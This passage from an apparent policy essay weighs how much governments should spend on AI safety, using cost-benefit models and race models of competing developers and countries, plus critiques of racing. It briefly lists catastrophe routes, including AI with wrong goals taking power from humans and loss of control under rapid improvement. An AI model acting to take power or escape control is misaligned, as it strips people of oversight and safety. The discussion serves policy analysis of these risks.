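The guess about risk therefore matters even more than the simulations suggest. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. People who accept those figures can still defend a very large safety budget, but if they put the risk at 1%, they must also value future generations or expect safety spending to work better than Jones assumes.

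### Counting up from projects

How well the money works depends on what it buys. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, begin with a list of projects, such as vaccine prototypes, early detection of new diseases, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation then follows the standard method of American agencies:

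1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. The package therefore lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

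The benefit exceeds the cost, and the package would break even if it lowered the risk by only 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1.

Their figure for the package's effect is a judgement, like Jones's ξ. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that all fit today's evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call their estimates of AI risk the most speculative of the three, and note that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were reworded slightly.

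Shulman and Thornley expect each dollar to reduce risk more than twenty times as much as Jones's baseline implies. At that rate, the first few hundred billion dollars easily pass the test, even with all ten years of cost included. The two estimates are compatible if the first projects reduce risk far more per dollar than later ones.

The gap between the two budgets is even wider for AI alone. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, while 1% of American GDP over the same period would be more than $3 trillion. Neither work lists AI safety projects that could use $3 trillion. Even with Shulman and Thornley's most cautious values, a $10 billion AI programme pays for itself if it has a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. A budget in the tens of billions can therefore be justified with much weaker assumptions than one of several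 percent of GDP, though even the smaller budget would exceed what governments now spend.

### One country among rivals

Jones models a decision-maker who has no rivals and whose spending can affect all the reducible risk. A single country's spending can affect only part of that risk. The following illustration adapts Jones's formulas to a single country, but the adaptation is not Jones's own.

Let k be the fraction of the reducible risk that a country's own spending can change. Its spending can then change a share φ × k of the total risk, where φ is the reducible fraction, or half of k at baseline. The test value falls from 3 to 3k, so safety spending is no longer worthwhile when k is below about one third. The test relies on an approximation, and the full equation gives a baseline value of 4.2, which puts the cut-off nearer 24%.

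| k | Approximate test value | Full test value | Best budget, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The budgets in the last column come from the full equation. The table uses Jones's accounting and a 1% risk, but the same numbers apply to a 10% risk if the country pays for all ten years.

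This result is a problem for the argument that a country should promote AI and fund safety because rivals will go ahead anyway. The more AI activity takes place abroad, beyond the country's influence, the smaller k becomes. If rivals' activity weakens the case for restraint, it also weakens the case for safety spending at home, unless that spending affects the risk from AI abroad.

A country's safety spending can reduce the risk from foreign AI in two ways. Some defences work wherever the danger starts. A vaccine, for example, protects people from an engineered virus whether the AI behind it was American or Chinese. Safety research can also spill over to foreign laboratories. Suppose that 20% of the reducible risk comes from a country's own models and the rest from models built abroad. With no spillover, k, the share of reducible risk that responds to the country's spending, is 0.2 and the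 best budget is zero. If the country publishes its methods and half of the foreign risk then responds as strongly as the domestic risk does, k rises to 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6, and the best budget is about 10% of GDP. By the approximate test, spending becomes worthwhile once a sixth of the foreign risk responds.

Spillovers from other countries' safety spending lower the test value. If foreign spending has already removed half of the reducible risk, the first dollar spent at home removes half as much risk as it otherwise would, so the test value halves. k also depends on whether rivals respond to a country's safety work by taking more or less care, which race models examine.

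The type of safety work also matters. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) compares two ways to make biological experiments safer. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases lowers the risk from every experiment, however many are under way, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. In AI, a safety method that many developers can use is like the monitoring, and guards for a single data centre are like the equipment.

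A small economy also gets less from safety spending, because in Jones's formula the risk depends on total spending, Nx. A country with a tenth of America's output that spends the same share of it spends only a tenth as much against the same worldwide danger. Its test value is 0.3 even if it can affect all the reducible risk, so it should spend nothing on its own. If ten such countries pooled their budgets, the value would return to 3. Shulman and Thornley similarly consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It is too expensive for the United States alone, on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a coalition that shares the cost.

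This penalty does not apply to local dangers. A country with a tenth as many hospitals pays roughly a tenth as much to check the AI tools in them, and its own patients get the benefit. The conclusion that a country should spend exactly nothing also depends on Jones's curve, on which the first dollar has only a limited effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that some spending is worthwhile even when the danger is small, if the cheapest measures are effective enough. For most small countries, then, a sensible budget would probably cover checks on the AI they use themselves, a few very cheap measures, and a share of joint projects.

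### Whether the growth is worth the danger

The discussion so far has assumed growth from AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs that growth against the risk of extinction but leaves out safety spending. In one version of the model, AI raises annual economic growth from 2% to 10% but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Jones calculates the largest risk at which the technology would still be worth using.

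How much safety spending makes sense depends mainly on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is above 1, well-being can't rise past a certain level, however much people consume.

| γ | Largest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Largest acceptable risk, if AI also halves the death rate |
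|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1%. Longer lives make a bigger difference, because a lower death rate and a lower extinction risk both give people more years to live. A government that promotes AI to improve medicine can therefore justify more risk than one that promotes it to raise incomes.

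In a simpler version of the model, the answer can change sharply with the assumed risk. With γ at 1 and an extinction risk of 1% for each year of use, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and humanity accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2% a year, the best choice is to stop immediately. Jones calls both yearly figures "completely made up". The answer also depends heavily on how the model values population. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* reworks the calculation, and its largest acceptable risk ranges from 8% to 52%.

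These limits compare a world with AI to a world without it. If rivals will build AI anyway, the country faces danger from abroad whether or not it builds its own. Suppose that danger is a 10% chance of extinction, and that the country would otherwise accept up to a 4.9% chance in exchange for growth. Building AI is then worthwhile only if it adds less than about 4.4 percentage points, which is 4.9% of the 90% chance of surviving the foreign danger. Danger from abroad is therefore no reason to accept more danger at home. The limit is lower still if a country that builds no AI can buy it from others, because it then gives up less growth by not building.

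### Speeding up or waiting

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress can make humanity safer in the long run. In their basic model, each level of technology has its own yearly risk of catastrophe. If humanity has to pass through a stage with a 0.1% yearly risk, the total risk is about 5% if that takes 50 years and about half that if it takes 25. If humanity stayed at that stage forever, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

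Wealth adds to the effect. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Under the best policy, risk first rises with technology and then falls. In this model, humanity has any chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. In one simulation, the chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by roughly 0.7 percentage points.

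This result has limits as a guide to AI growth policy. It is strongest when danger comes from having a technology. When danger comes from developing something new, speed may make no difference, just as the time between rounds of Russian roulette doesn't change the odds. Training a model stronger than any before it carries at least some of this danger. Speed can also increase the danger if several new technologies are more dangerous together than one after another.

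The basic result also assumes that all technologies speed up together, but AI subsidies speed up only AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case in which safety improves on a fixed schedule while a risky technology accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival drops to zero. AI policy could resemble this case if inspections, laws or safety research cannot keep up with the models.

The benefit from wealth depends on governments choosing the right level of safety. Shulman and Thornley argue that they now spend far too little on it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. Their work supports avoiding permanent stagnation more than it supports subsidising the most powerful models.

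*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about adoption. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one that may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors can't switch back. Society doesn't know whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely. The best policy is therefore to adopt slowly, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

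In one numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that adopted the technology cannot go back. After 20 years without trouble, the estimated chance of a disaster falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because its benefits are so far in the future that a short delay sacrifices little.

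The conclusion depends on the size of the damage. Where the damage would be smaller than the sector's output, faster growth calls for more adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can also become the best policy if regulation or other measures prevent misuse. Safety investment that achieved this would help justify promoting AI. Without regulation, firms adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a better safety record.

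Acemoglu and Lensman's model has no rival country. If there is a rival, waiting still protects a country from harms that fall on its own users. Their example is a school system that adopts language models, finds that students learn less, and cannot go back. A country that waits can see what happens in foreign schools before adopting the models in its own. Waiting gives little protection against an AI-assisted cyberattack from abroad, and the country may lose customers and skilled workers. A government can therefore promote AI now in uses where mistakes are easy to reverse and delay it where they are hard to reverse, even if its rivals adopt AI everywhere at once.

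## What models of technology races say about safety investment

Race models study how rivals react to each other, which cost-benefit models leave out. When one country takes more care, its rival may do the same or may see a chance to overtake. Race models use invented numbers, so they cannot measure the danger from AI, but they show which assumptions make safety investment work. The models below assume that the race is happening and that rivals cannot agree to stop together.

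### A lead pays for safety

Much of the later work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the outcome depends on four quantities:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI.
- The safety level (s) runs from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. It is also the chance that the winning team's AI works without causing a disaster.
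- The winning score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds losing to a rival, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Subtracting safety from capability is the simplest form of the safety-performance tradeoff, since each added unit of safety slows a team by the same amount.

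Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by L. The leader can work out how much safety it can afford:

1. If the follower accepts defeat, its payoff is (1 − e) × s, where s is the leader's safety level.
2. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − L. It then wins, with a payoff of about s − L.
3. Overtaking pays if s − L is more than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > L / e.
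4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = L / e, or full safety if L / e is 1 or more.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but explain it only in words. The teams could also get stuck at a lower level of safety, but both would prefer this one.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That would give the follower a payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it lost. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

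| Lead | Safety if enmity is 0.25 | Safety if enmity is 0.5 | Safety if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In this model, a leader that decides to be more careful makes things worse, because a less careful follower overtakes it. Growth policy can improve safety, but only in the leading country. With enmity of 0.5, adding 0.1 to the lead adds 0.2 to the safety level. If the follower's government promotes AI instead and cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the winner's safety level halves. If both governments promote AI equally, the lead and the safety level stay the same. If the follower keeps catching up, the race becomes more dangerous until the two are level, then safer as the follower pulls ahead.

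Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, and it works for both sides. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. If every company pledges half and values the donations as highly as winning the money itself, enmity in effect halves. A lead of 0.2 with an initial enmity of 0.5 then supports a safety level of 0.8. The pledge takes effect only if all competitors sign, and a company that had just won the race might be powerful enough to break it.

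The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and every team knows all the capabilities. With enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. With enmity of 0.5, it is 42% for two and 67% for five. A government that subsidises a new national competitor may therefore raise that chance even if the competitor never takes the lead.

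### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores of a and b, the first state's chance of winning is:

exp(m × a) / (exp(m × a) + exp(m × b))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small advantage matters. When m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its score. A state that is 0.2 ahead has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the state with the better score becomes certain to win, and the formula L / e applies again.

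More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. States have less reason to cut safety early in a field's development, when nobody knows which approach will work.

Learning a rival's position can either raise or lower the risk. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength suspects that it is behind and skips precautions to keep up. If it learns that the rival is far ahead, it has little to gain from skipping them, and the leader can also take more care. If the two states learn that they are nearly level, both cut safety sharply. In one example with enmity of 0.9, sharing this information makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. Armstrong and colleagues had stressed the danger of such information, and the newer model shows that the danger arises only when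 the race is highly decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles and had 40 by 1961, when the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model, but it is weak evidence for the model because they chose it as an illustration.

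The AI race today is partly open, because anyone can compare released models on public tests, and partly secret, because laboratories also have unreleased models. Publishing test results might push close rivals to cut corners on safety if a lead of a few months could bring lasting dominance. Openness is more likely to help if the race has no finish line, as Prasad and Welch think, because a short lead then matters less.

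The race models discussed so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause one. Each state then controls only part of the total risk and has less reason to be careful. If each controls half, enmity is 0.9 and nobody knows anyone's capability, states may choose a safety level only 55% as high as when only the winner poses a risk. In the cost-benefit models, safety budgets also shrank when spending could affect a smaller share of the risk.

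In this model, a government that especially fears a disaster also chooses less safety when its rival is less worried than when its rival is equally worried.

### The laggard that gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead always makes the winner safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds conditions in which a longer lead makes the race more dangerous. It models a race over time in which states can deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks.

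If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But if the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, the laggard will cut corners on safety to try to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

Hostility can determine whether a laggard waits for a safe version of the technology or deploys a risky one. Suppose a laggard that waits has a 10% chance of winning. If it deploys the risky version now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 40% chance of losing and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. With the payoffs from the earlier model and enmity of 0.3, waiting is worth 0.73 and gambling 0.68, so the laggard waits. With enmity of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.19 and gambling 0.44, so it gambles. If the laggard then caught up enough that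 waiting gave it an even chance of winning, waiting would be worth 0.55, more than the same gamble, and it would wait even with enmity of 0.9.

In the earlier model, the follower takes no precautions when the two teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1. This does no harm because the follower always loses. If luck also affected the outcome, the follower would sometimes win, and its lack of precautions would be dangerous.

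A policy that holds a rival back can therefore reduce the danger or increase it. Chip export controls, for example, may leave a moderately hostile rival too weak to try anything risky, but they may leave a very hostile rival strong enough to take risks and too far behind to win without them. A government needs to know how bad its rival thinks losing would be before it counts its own lead as a safety measure.

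### When safer technology invites more risk

Stafford and colleagues also find that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer reduces total risk by less than expected, or even increases it. This is because competitors respond to the added safety by taking more risks, an effect known as risk compensation.

Suppose a state gains 10 units by deploying a weapon, and a disaster would cost it 100. If the chance of disaster is 12%, the expected loss is 12, so the state doesn't deploy the weapon and the risk is zero. If researchers then cut the chance of disaster to 8%, the expected loss falls to 8, so the state deploys the weapon and the risk rises from zero to 8%. Further research reduces the risk again, but even at 2% it is higher than it was before the state deployed the weapon.

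Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a milder version, in which researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems act on human values and tell every company and government about it. Years later, the systems in use are just as risky as before, because companies built more powerful systems to beat their rivals instead of using the discovery to make the same systems safer. Users can explore this scenario in GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*.

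Companies can offset safety improvements by building more powerful systems, but only until further performance becomes too expensive. After that, safety improvements do reduce risk. Reckless companies may already be at that point, because safety worries never held them back. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are careless, and small improvements may help least when companies are already fairly careful.

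In this model, total risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination very unlikely in practice. It is therefore safer to plan for the other result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a smaller benefit than expected.

Risk compensation, in which safety work leads a laboratory to deploy more capability, can occur without a rival. The online essay *Notes on risk compensation* models a single laboratory that chooses how much capability (C) to deploy after others have done an amount of safety work (S). The chance of survival is exp(−C / S), and the laboratory's payoff if everyone survives is C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. One more unit of capability raises the payoff by a fraction 1 / (C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a fraction 1 / S. The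 laboratory adds capability until these fractions are equal, at C = S − k.

The table shows the results when k is 1. In the last two columns, the laboratory cannot deploy more than 3 units of capability.

| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
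| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

Without a limit, each increase in safety work in the table lowers the chance of survival, even though the laboratory understands the risk and is better off by its own standards. If there is a limit, more safety work raises the chance of survival once the laboratory reaches that limit. The essay compares this to flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes. But once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer.

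Evidence from outside AI is mixed on risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when safety improves. An early study found that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, and the effect seems especially strong in NASCAR races, where going slightly faster can win. Many other studies have found little or no effect. The essay concludes that risk compensation probably offsets only some of the safety gains in most cases, in part because people take time to adjust.

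How much this matters for AI depends on whether developers are holding back. One reader of the essay replied that they were not, so safety work had no restraint to erode. That could change if developers begin to delay or limit powerful models because of safety fears. Safety research would then be more useful if it made planned models safer than if it made a dangerous model just safe enough to release. Governments could also limit capability directly, or fund tests that reveal dangers developers have underestimated.

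### When careless developers set the norm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whoever is doing well, whereas the models above assume that competitors calculate their best move. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and work at a speed of 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and work at a higher speed, s, but each has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

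Suppose a large prize is close, so that other income hardly matters. The model averages each developer's payoff over the length of the race, so a prize that arrives s times sooner counts s times as much.

- Two safe developers each get half the prize.
- An unsafe developer always beats a safe one and takes the whole prize, worth s × (1 − p) after allowing for setbacks.
- Two unsafe developers share the prize, so each gets half of s × (1 − p).

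Developers as a group do better by all being safe if ½ is more than half of s × (1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1 / s. Safe behaviour tends to spread only if it earns more when the payoffs against both types of opponent are added up. A safe developer's total is ½ + 0, and an unsafe developer's is 1½ × s × (1 − p). Safety therefore spreads if p > 1 − 1 / (3s). If skipping precautions makes development 50% faster, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

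| Chance of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Safety rules improve the outcome only when the risk is in a middle range. When it is lower, they slow down development that would have been worth the risk, and when it is higher, developers are careful anyway. Adding competitors widens the middle range. When the prize is near, starting out safe and then copying the opponent's last move doesn't help, because an unsafe opponent is too far ahead by the time the developer responds. A government that hopes to be careful for as long as its rivals are would have the same problem.

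When the prize is far away, steady income matters more than speed, and safe behaviour usually spreads by itself. Developers may then be too cautious, remaining safe when setbacks are unlikely even though they would earn more by taking risks.

"Worth the risk" here leaves out harm to the public. In the main version of the model, a setback hurts only the developer that caused it, though the results for a nearby prize also hold if competitors share the loss. If every dollar a developer lost in a setback came with nine dollars of damage to outsiders, safe development would be better for society whenever the chance of a setback was above about 3%, instead of 33%. For a technology that can harm outsiders, the range of risk levels at which safety rules suppress useful innovation may therefore be very small.

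Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add penalties and rewards. In one version, safe developers can slow down an unsafe opponent, but this slows them too. In another, they can speed up a safe one. In the middle range of risk, penalties work well even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender. But where setbacks are unlikely, effective penalties suppress fast development that would have benefited developers as a group. Rewards avoid this problem, but in the middle range they usually reduce unsafe behaviour less than penalties do.

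Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high. But developers that give rewards do worse than safe developers that only receive them, so few keep giving them. A government could solve this by providing the rewards itself, such as faster permits or more computing power for developers that meet a safety standard. This would promote both growth and safety, although the model only covers rewards that developers give one another.

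### Cheaper computing power

Many growth policies make computing power cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what this does to safety when developers divide the computing power they buy between performance and precautions:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 3 means odds of three to one, or a 75% chance. A and B measure a developer's productivity. The parameters α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety is to achieve as performance rises.

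If computing power gets cheaper and a developer doubles the amount it uses for both safety and performance, safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α, β and θ are all 0.5, safety rises by 19%. If θ is 1.5 instead, safety falls by 16%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra precautions remove.

For identical developers, cheaper computing power makes the race safer if θ is below α / β and more dangerous if θ is above that ratio. A tax on computing power has the opposite effect. Data centre subsidies could therefore help or harm safety, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues found much less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

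A government can also subsidise one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can no longer compete, and the favoured developer can spend so heavily on safety that the chance of disaster approaches zero. This assumes the developer cares about performance only as a way to win. A company that also earned more from a stronger model might keep improving its performance after its rivals dropped out.

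Smaller subsidies are less reliable. When higher performance makes safety much harder, helping the more productive developer is better than helping the weaker one, but giving no subsidy can be safer still. Helping a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rival often backfires, because the rival cuts its own precautions to keep up. Supporting the more careful developer is the better choice if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims on many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them.

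These results are hard to apply to two competing governments. In the model, an outsider who wants to reduce the risk sets the prices. If the United States and China subsidised their own companies equally, neither side would gain the overwhelming advantage that makes a large subsidy safe, and the effect would be closer to a general price cut. Labelling a subsidy as safety funding does not fully solve the problem, because a developer can use the same chips for safety and for performance, and a grant for one frees money for the other.

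### Publishing safety research or keeping it at home

The earlier cost-benefit calculation for a single country assumed that publishing safety methods lowers the risk from foreign AI and changes nothing else. In a race, publishing a method also changes how hard each side competes.

In an example that extends Armstrong and colleagues' model, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety level starts at 0.4. A new method then reduces how much safety slows a team by 25%, so a safety level of s sets the team back by only 0.75 × s in the race.

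| Who can use the method | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40 | 60% |
| Only the leader | 0.80 | 20% |
| Both | 0.53 | 47% |
| Only the follower | 0.32 | 68% |

If both competitors can use the method, the race becomes safer, because precautions take less time and so skipping them gains a competitor less of a lead. The discoveries that cause risk compensation work differently, because they make powerful systems less dangerous to build and therefore more attractive.

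The leader's safety level rises most if only the leader has the safety method, because it can then be more careful without giving up its lead. If only the follower has the method, the follower can overtake more easily, so the leader has to cut back on safety to stay ahead. A following country that funds safety research and keeps the results secret may therefore make the race more dangerous. It would do better to publish the results.

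The case for secrecy is weaker than it looks in the table. It depends on a laboratory knowing that it is the leader, and the leader can change. Most AI users are not racing to build the strongest model, so they can benefit from a published method without threatening anyone's lead.

Publication can make the race more dangerous if the research also helps the follower build stronger models. In this example, publication gives both sides a 25% saving on safety. If it also narrows the lead by more than 25%, from 0.2 to below 0.15, the race is more dangerous than if nobody had the method. Governments therefore have good reason to publish methods for testing and controlling existing models, but more reason to hesitate before publishing safety research that also makes models more capable.

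### When safety investment helps, fails or backfires

The effect of safety investment depends on what it pays for and on how competitors respond.

| Assumption | Effect on risk | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Research makes precautions cheaper for everyone and does not narrow the lead | Lowers it | Extension of Armstrong and colleagues |
| Developers already build the most powerful systems they can | Lowers it | Modeling Cooperation |
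| Extra computing power improves safety faster than higher performance undermines it | Lowers it | Jensen and colleagues |
| Rewards or penalties favour safe developers where unsafe behaviour would otherwise spread | Lowers it | Han and colleagues |
| A rule requires precautions that developers would take anyway | No change | Han and colleagues |
| Developers use each safety gain to build more powerful systems | Little or no change | Modeling Cooperation |
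| The leader takes more care than its lead allows | Raises it, because a less careful follower wins | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Only the follower gets cheaper precautions | Raises it | Extension of Armstrong and colleagues |
| Published research narrows the lead by a larger percentage than it cuts the cost of safety | Raises it | Extension of Armstrong and colleagues |
| A technology becomes just safe enough for states to start using it | Can raise it | *Safety Not Guaranteed* |

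## The objection that pairing growth with safety accepts a race

The race models in the last section assume that the race is happening and that rivals cannot agree to stop. Critics of racing think governments accept this too easily. Against a policy of promoting AI and paying for safety, their objection has three parts:

- The policy speeds up the rivals it claims only to be answering, because they see the new data centres and respond.
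- It uses a safety budget to justify the extra speed.
- It gives up on an agreement before anyone has found out whether rivals would accept one.

If all three are true, a government that calls rival AI inevitable helps make it so, and its safety spending offsets only part of the danger its policy created.

### Speeding up the rivals

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in no country's interest. It defines a country as racing if its main aim in frontier development is to reach AGI before anyone else. It describes the case for racing as resting on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who gets there first, and somebody else is racing or soon will be.

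They dispute the last assumption in particular. They argue that no country is certain to race, and that a country that holds back makes its opponents much less likely to race. A country that races persuades its opponents that they have to race too and that joint restraint is hopeless. In mid-2025 they saw few signs of a real race, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. But they take no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race regardless, and many people who believe a race is inevitable think that is the current situation.

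This part of the objection doesn't apply to most growth policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves say that competing for economic gains isn't racing because it has no finish line, just as there is no "GDP race". When a government helps its factories and hospitals buy existing AI, rivals face stiffer competition but have no reason to fear sudden domination. The objection is much stronger against a plan like the "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI that a US congressional commission proposed in 2024.

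Data centres are harder to classify. A foreign government that sees a large one being built cannot easily tell whether it will serve hospitals or train the strongest model yet. The government that subsidises it could restrict what the owner trains there and let outsiders check that the owner complies.

A government could also stop describing its AI policy as a race. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, but according to Transformer, much of the plan concerns the wide use of American technology, faster construction and government purchasing. A government could pursue these aims without announcing a race, and doing so would not slow growth.

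### Safety money as an excuse for speed

Supporters of racing say that fast development helps safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and can use those models as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research, but they list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- AI with the wrong goals takes power from humans.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to seize power.
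- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Many smaller disruptions build up until society cannot recover.
- People gradually hand over control to AI because competition pushes them to.

Technical work on alignment (making AI act as its makers intend) removes only the first danger. The others also need laws, treaties and institutions, and legislatures and diplomats cannot speed up their work to match faster progress in AI.

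Speed also makes technical safety research less useful. Much of it consists of tests and forecasts, which help only if someone can hold back a model that turns out to be dangerous. Researchers also have less time to work. If development doubles in speed, they have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one arrives. A government could double the number of researchers to compensate, but some experiments have to be done one after another.

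These arguments against speed give no reason to spend less on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a recent critique of racing, urges the United States to improve AI safety both on its own and with other countries. Safety spending becomes an excuse for racing when the people who spend the money have no power to delay anything. A government can show that they do have this power by stating in advance which test results would stop a release and who would decide. A hospital can easily do the same because it is free to refuse a tool that misses tumours, but it would be much harder for a national project under orders to beat China.

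### Giving up on agreement

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, its supporters' beliefs that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

One danger of a race is war. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a reason to attack the project's data centres before it was finished. Better security could protect the American lead by stopping China from stealing the model, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

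Loss of control is another danger. Superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to keep up, and such fast improvement would also leave the least time to work out how to control it.

The third danger is that a race meant to protect democracy could end democracy at home. The few people in charge of an AI that could defeat any foreign army would also have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens.

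Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust game, not a prisoner's dilemma.

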